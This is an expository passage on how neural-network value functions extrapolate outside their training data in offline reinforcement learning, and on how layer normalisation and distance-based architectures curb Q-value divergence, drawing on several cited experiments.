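*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for any number of inputs, the prediction of a two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line as the input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction. The gap between the slope and its final value shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the distance from the origin. The proof assumes infinitely wide layers and tiny training steps, so that the neural tangent kernel stays constant. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, predictions became almost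 perfectly linear as soon as the inputs left the training range.

Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks could learn linear functions correctly even far from the data, provided that the training points lay in every direction from the origin. The errors were much larger when one input had the same value in every training example. Narrow behaviour policies produce similar data. If a robot always pushes with nearly the same force, the data contain little information about how the value depends on force.

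### Reversion to a constant

Networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images and text, often behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated digits and noisy photographs. The predictions drifted towards a constant, close to the one that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. With squared error, that constant is the average of the training targets.

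Each layer's weights respond mainly to patterns that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the bias terms, which are the same for every input. In the trained networks, the bias terms alone gave a prediction close to the best constant. This pattern has exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network, and the researchers cannot fully explain when it holds.

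In one test, a network predicted the reward for each option it had when shown an image, much like a Q-function with a separate output for each action. It could choose a class or abstain, and the reward was 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for choosing any given class (0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4) and 0 for abstaining. A network that reverts to these constants therefore abstains on unfamiliar images.

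Reversion would be less safe in Q-learning, which has a target only for the recorded action. The best constant for each action's output is then the average target over the states in which the behaviour policy took that action. If a player used a certain move only when about to win, the average for that move would be high, and the greedy policy might choose it on any unfamiliar screen.

### Other activation functions

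In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) tested whether smoother units avoid straight-line extrapolation. They trained networks with 64 hidden units to reproduce $x^2$ between −3 and 3, then tested them outside that range. A ReLU network continues with the slope at the edge, about 6, so it predicts about 27 at $x = 6$, where the correct value is 36. Sigmoid units level off in both directions, and so did the network built from them, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

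GELU units, which are common in transformers, are close to zero for very negative inputs and close to linear for large positive ones. Each unit therefore grows in only one direction, but a trained network usually contains units that grow in opposite directions, so its predictions grow on both sides. The GELU network predicted about 1,100 at $x = 200$ and 1,180 at $x = -200$, while the correct value at both points is 40,000. Of 15 networks with between 4 and 128 hidden units, 14 grew on both sides.

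Rocha and colleagues attribute the two patterns to different conditions. They expect predictions to grow without limit in networks with few input dimensions, unbounded outputs and no normalisation, and to revert to a constant when the inputs have many dimensions or when normalisation or the output layer limits the predictions.

### Actions as inputs and actions as outputs

Given these conditions, straight-line growth is the main risk in robot control, where the action is a low-dimensional input and the output is unbounded. The estimated value can keep rising as the action becomes more extreme.

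Atari networks have a separate output for each action, so the estimate cannot grow along an action direction. Because the input is a stack of images, estimates may revert to a constant on unfamiliar screens, although Kang, Setlur and colleagues did not test Q-learning.

Neither result covers the most important case in the Atari tandem experiments, a rare action in a familiar state. Because the state is familiar, its signal should not shrink in the shared layers. Only the output weights for the rare action have had little training, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well weights fitted to a few screens work on the others.

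### From a straight line to an extreme action

A small example shows what straight-line growth does to a value function. Suppose a robot can push with any force $a$ from 0 to 1, and the true value is $20a - 20a^2$. The best force is 0.5, with a value of 5, and full force is worth 0. The data contain only forces up to 0.3, where the value is 4.2 and the slope is 8. If the network fits the data exactly and then continues with that slope, its estimate for full force is 4.2 + 8 × 0.7 = 9.8.

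A straight line always reaches its maximum at one end of the range, so the greedy policy chooses full force. Bootstrapping then passes the value 9.8, almost twice the best the robot can achieve, back to earlier states. If the slope at the edge of the data had been negative, the maximum would have stayed among the recorded forces.

The kernel shows how training produces such slopes. Take a single ReLU unit with an input weight of 1, an output weight of 1 and a bias of 0. For positive inputs $x$ and $y$, the gradients with respect to the two weights contribute $xy$ each and the bias contributes 1, so

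$$k(x,y) = 2xy + 1$$

The kernel entry of the input 1 with itself is 3, and its entry with the input 10 is 21. An update at 1 therefore moves the prediction at 10 seven times as far as it moves the prediction at 1.

*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* maps the kernel for a two-layer ReLU network with two inputs and 10,000 hidden units. An update at (0.1, 0.2) moved the prediction at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much as the prediction at (0.1, 0.2) itself. The paper also proves that, in a two-layer network, the kernel entry between an input and a multiple of itself grows in proportion to that multiple. Robot actions usually have a fixed range, often −1 to 1, so they cannot lie as far out as (4, 4), but the map still shows that distant inputs respond more than near ones.

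This explains why the policy drifts to the edge of the allowed range. Updates that raise the values of recorded actions raise the values of extreme actions even more, until the extreme actions become the greedy ones. In runs that diverged, the greedy action also had the largest sum of kernel entries with all the recorded pairs. Each update therefore raised its value more than any other action's, so it stayed greedy and the targets kept rising with it, which sustained the self-excitation loop.

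### Following the value gradient outside the data

A robot experiment shows how misleading high estimates outside the data can be. In *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate recorded actions. The policy turns random numbers into an action over several steps, and the researchers nudged each step in the direction that most rapidly increased a separate Q-network's estimate.

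The simplest way to find this direction is to evaluate the Q-network at the half-finished action. However, half-finished actions are partly noise, and the network had never trained on them. Across 20 simulated manipulation tasks, this method produced actions with higher estimated values than any other method compared, including drawing several actions from the imitation policy and keeping the one with the highest estimate. Yet the robot performed poorly, and its actions were further from the recorded actions than those of any other gradient method.

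The researchers' method first guesses the finished action in one large step and takes the gradient at that guess. It reached lower estimated values but performed better than earlier methods that adjust actions during use. On the easiest of five harder goal-reaching tasks, however, the gradient at the half-finished action worked better.

The experiment helps separate extrapolation from bootstrapping. The Q-network learned by implicit Q-learning, so the inflated estimates did not come from targets that used unrecorded actions. The network still assigned high values to actions outside the data, and a search for high values found them.

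### How layer normalisation limits the kernel

Layer normalisation changes the shape of these extrapolations. For each input, it subtracts the mean from the numbers entering a layer's units, then divides by their standard deviation. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do 10, 20 and 30.

In a two-layer network, the prediction becomes

$$f(x) = a\cdot\sigma\big(\psi(Wx+b)\big)$$

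where $W$ holds the input weights, $b$ the biases and $a$ the output weights, σ is the ReLU function and ψ is the normalisation. The effect on the kernel follows from moving an input further and further out in one direction:

1. The numbers $Wx + b$ grow in proportion to the distance, and the biases become negligible. Normalisation cancels the growth, so the hidden units settle at values that depend only on the direction. The prediction levels off.
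2. The gradient with respect to the output weights is the list of hidden-unit values. It therefore settles too, whereas without normalisation it would keep growing.
3. The gradient with respect to the input weights contains the input itself, which grows. It also contains the sensitivity of the normalised numbers to a small change, which shrinks at the same rate because the spread is larger. The product settles.
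4. The gradient with respect to the biases contains the shrinking sensitivity without the growing input, so it falls to zero.

With layer normalisation, every part of the gradient at the distant input is bounded, so the input's kernel entry with a recorded pair stays below a fixed limit. The proof in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* establishes this limit but does not show that the entry falls with distance. The evidence for that decrease is a second map, for the same network with layer normalisation, in which the kernel peaks at (0.1, 0.2) and fades as the inputs get further away. A likely reason is that distant inputs differ mainly in direction after normalisation, and inputs in different directions activate different hidden units. If so, a distant input in the same direction as a recorded one could remain strongly coupled to it.

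*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek and Whittle, 2025) proves a more general result for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. A single normalised layer keeps the output bounded for every input, whereas a broad class of networks without one can give extremely large outputs. The paper's experiments with networks of ordinary size were consistent with this. A bounded output can still be wrong. In the pushing example, an estimate that levelled off at 4.2 would make full force look as good as the best recorded push, and a small additional error could make it look better.

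### Tests on offline data

The study that produced the kernel maps also compared layer normalisation with other common remedies by training an actor-critic method on recorded data from a simulated walking robot. The target network was a copy of the current Q-network instead of a slow average of its past weights. For each remedy, the study tracked the largest eigenvalue, which is positive when errors grow.

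| Remedy | Largest eigenvalue | Value estimates |
|---|---|---|
| None | Large | Diverge |
| Weight decay or dropout | About the same as with no remedy | Diverge |
| Weight normalisation on the output layer | Clearly lower | Diverge less |
| Batch normalisation | Low at first, then rises | Oscillate widely |
| Layer normalisation | Low | Stable |

Dropout switches off random units during training, and weight decay shrinks the weights. Shrinking all the weights rescales the whole kernel, so its largest eigenvalue gets smaller but keeps its sign, which may be why weight decay did not help. Batch normalisation rescales each unit using its mean and spread over a batch of training examples. The researchers suspect it failed because recorded actions and the policy's own actions share these statistics although they come from different distributions.

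The more practical test used a random 1% of the transitions from nine robot-control datasets. Every method the researchers tried had diverged in this setting. They added layer normalisation to the Q-networks of existing offline methods and summed the scores over the nine tasks. An expert would score about 100 on each task.

| Method | Total score on 1% of the data | Total with layer normalisation |
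|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning (CQL) | 50 | 300 |
| TD3+BC, which penalises departures from the recorded actions | 70 | 228 |

Layer normalisation hardly changed the scores on the full datasets. This pattern suggests that it helps mainly by controlling extrapolation, because a general improvement in learning should have raised those scores too. It does not make up for the missing data, however, since a total of 300 is an average of 33 per task, and the best methods average more than 90 on the full datasets.

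Layer normalisation also helped on six maze datasets in which many of the recorded routes were poor. It raised the average score of one existing method from about 30 to 73, and its score in one of the large mazes from 1.6 to 47.8. More frequent sampling of successful transitions raised the average to 81. The feature penalty that Kumar and colleagues proposed for offline learning made no real difference to this method, even after an extensive search for the best setting.

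Layer normalisation also helps when the agent learns by interacting with its environment. On two simulated robots, an actor-critic method without a slowly averaged target network scored close to zero. With layer normalisation added, it did as well as the standard version that uses one.

### Swapping the architecture and the objective

Layer normalisation changes the network but not the training objective, and those tests don't vary the objective separately. Kang, Kim and Oh (2026) do so in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, which studies value functions that take a state and a goal and estimate how soon the agent can get from one to the other. In a maze, an ordinary network gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even when a wall made the route long. The researchers call this *overgeneralisation*. It concerns pairs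 of states and goals, whereas the tandem experiments concern rare actions, but the proposed causes are similar.

The experiment started from two existing methods, GCIVL and QRL, which differ in both network and training objective. GCIVL trains an ordinary network with bootstrapped targets. QRL uses constrained optimisation, and its network, IQE, can only represent functions that behave like travel distances, in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Pairing each network with each training objective gives four combinations.

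| Objective | Ordinary network | Distance-like network |
|---|---|---|
| GCIVL | High values leak through walls | Much less leakage, better results in mazes, sometimes worse in manipulation |
| QRL | Fails to estimate the values | Accurate maze values, but almost no success in manipulation |

The leakage mostly depended on the network. The failure in manipulation tasks, such as moving cubes with a robot arm, depended on the QRL objective, since it occurred with both networks. With the original methods, QRL reached its goals 75% of the time in a large maze with a four-legged robot, compared with 16% for GCIVL. In a task with a single cube, QRL succeeded 5% of the time and GCIVL 53%.

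Kang, Kim and Oh then designed a network that maps the state to one point and the goal to another, and defines the value as minus the distance between them. They trained it with the unchanged GCIVL objective.

| Task | Ordinary network, success rate | New network, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 72% | 88% |
| Large maze | 16% | 52% |
| Giant maze | 0% | 1% |
| Single cube | 53% | 68% |
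| Scene with drawers, windows and locks | 42% | 64% |

The new value network was not enough on its own in the giant maze. A method that also plans intermediate goals reached 83% there, compared with 65% for an older planning method with an ordinary value network.

Another bootstrapped objective gave similar results. At the best setting for each network, the new design raised success from 41% to 54% in the large maze and from 47% to 54% with the single cube. QRL's distance-like network reached only 28% with the cube, so an architecture that helps in one kind of task can hurt in another.

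The paper also includes value maps for contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell the goals that followed a state from randomly chosen ones, with no bootstrapped target. When the network combined its representations of the state and the goal by multiplying them, high values again leaked through the walls. When it used the distance between them, there was little leakage, though the maps had other irregular errors. This suggests that the leakage does not need bootstrapping, but the evidence is limited to maps from one maze, with no success rates.

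### What a successful change of architecture proves

In the maze experiments, a new network performed much better with the same data and objective, so the network's architecture contributes to the failure, though it may not be the only cause. Layer normalisation stops runaway errors by changing the kernel, but removing bootstrapping stops them too, so the effect of layer normalisation doesn't show that the kernel is a more basic cause than bootstrapping.

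A defender of the missing-data view could also reply that an architecture can contain information that the data lack. A network whose design suited one of the two cliff grids with identical records would do well there and badly on the other. A good match of this kind may be why the distance-like network works in mazes, where the value of a state does behave like a travel distance. Rocha and colleagues argue similarly that, for neural networks in general, the known architectural repairs succeed only where a person has built in the right structure. On this view, a better architecture makes better predictions where data are missing, but the missing data are still the reason it has to extrapolate.

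Layer normalisation is harder to explain this way, because it builds in no knowledge of any particular task. It helps most where data are scarce, which fits the view that ordinary networks extrapolate too strongly. But the clearest evidence for its benefits concerns value divergence. Ostrovski and colleagues found that their passive Atari networks still played badly after the inflated values had disappeared, so fixing inflation may not fix a wrong ranking of actions.

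A tandem experiment could separate these effects, but nobody appears to have published one that compares Q-networks with and without layer normalisation. Chen and colleagues' tandem agents come closest, because DreamerV3 uses layer normalisation by default. They still did worse than the active agents, which weakens any claim that layer normalisation closes the gap. But those agents learned a world model and had no Q-function, and the experiment had no comparison group without normalisation.

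The most informative test would be a forked tandem in robot control, where actions are inputs and the kernel maps apply directly. It would run both the original network and its copy with and without layer normalisation, and train the copies on observed returns to rule out self-excitation. If normalised copies kept much more of their skill than unnormalised ones, the shape of the network's extrapolation would explain part of the collapse even without bootstrapping. The same test would be harder to interpret in Atari, because a rare action in a familiar state is not a distant input, so a limit on distant predictions may hardly affect its predicted value.
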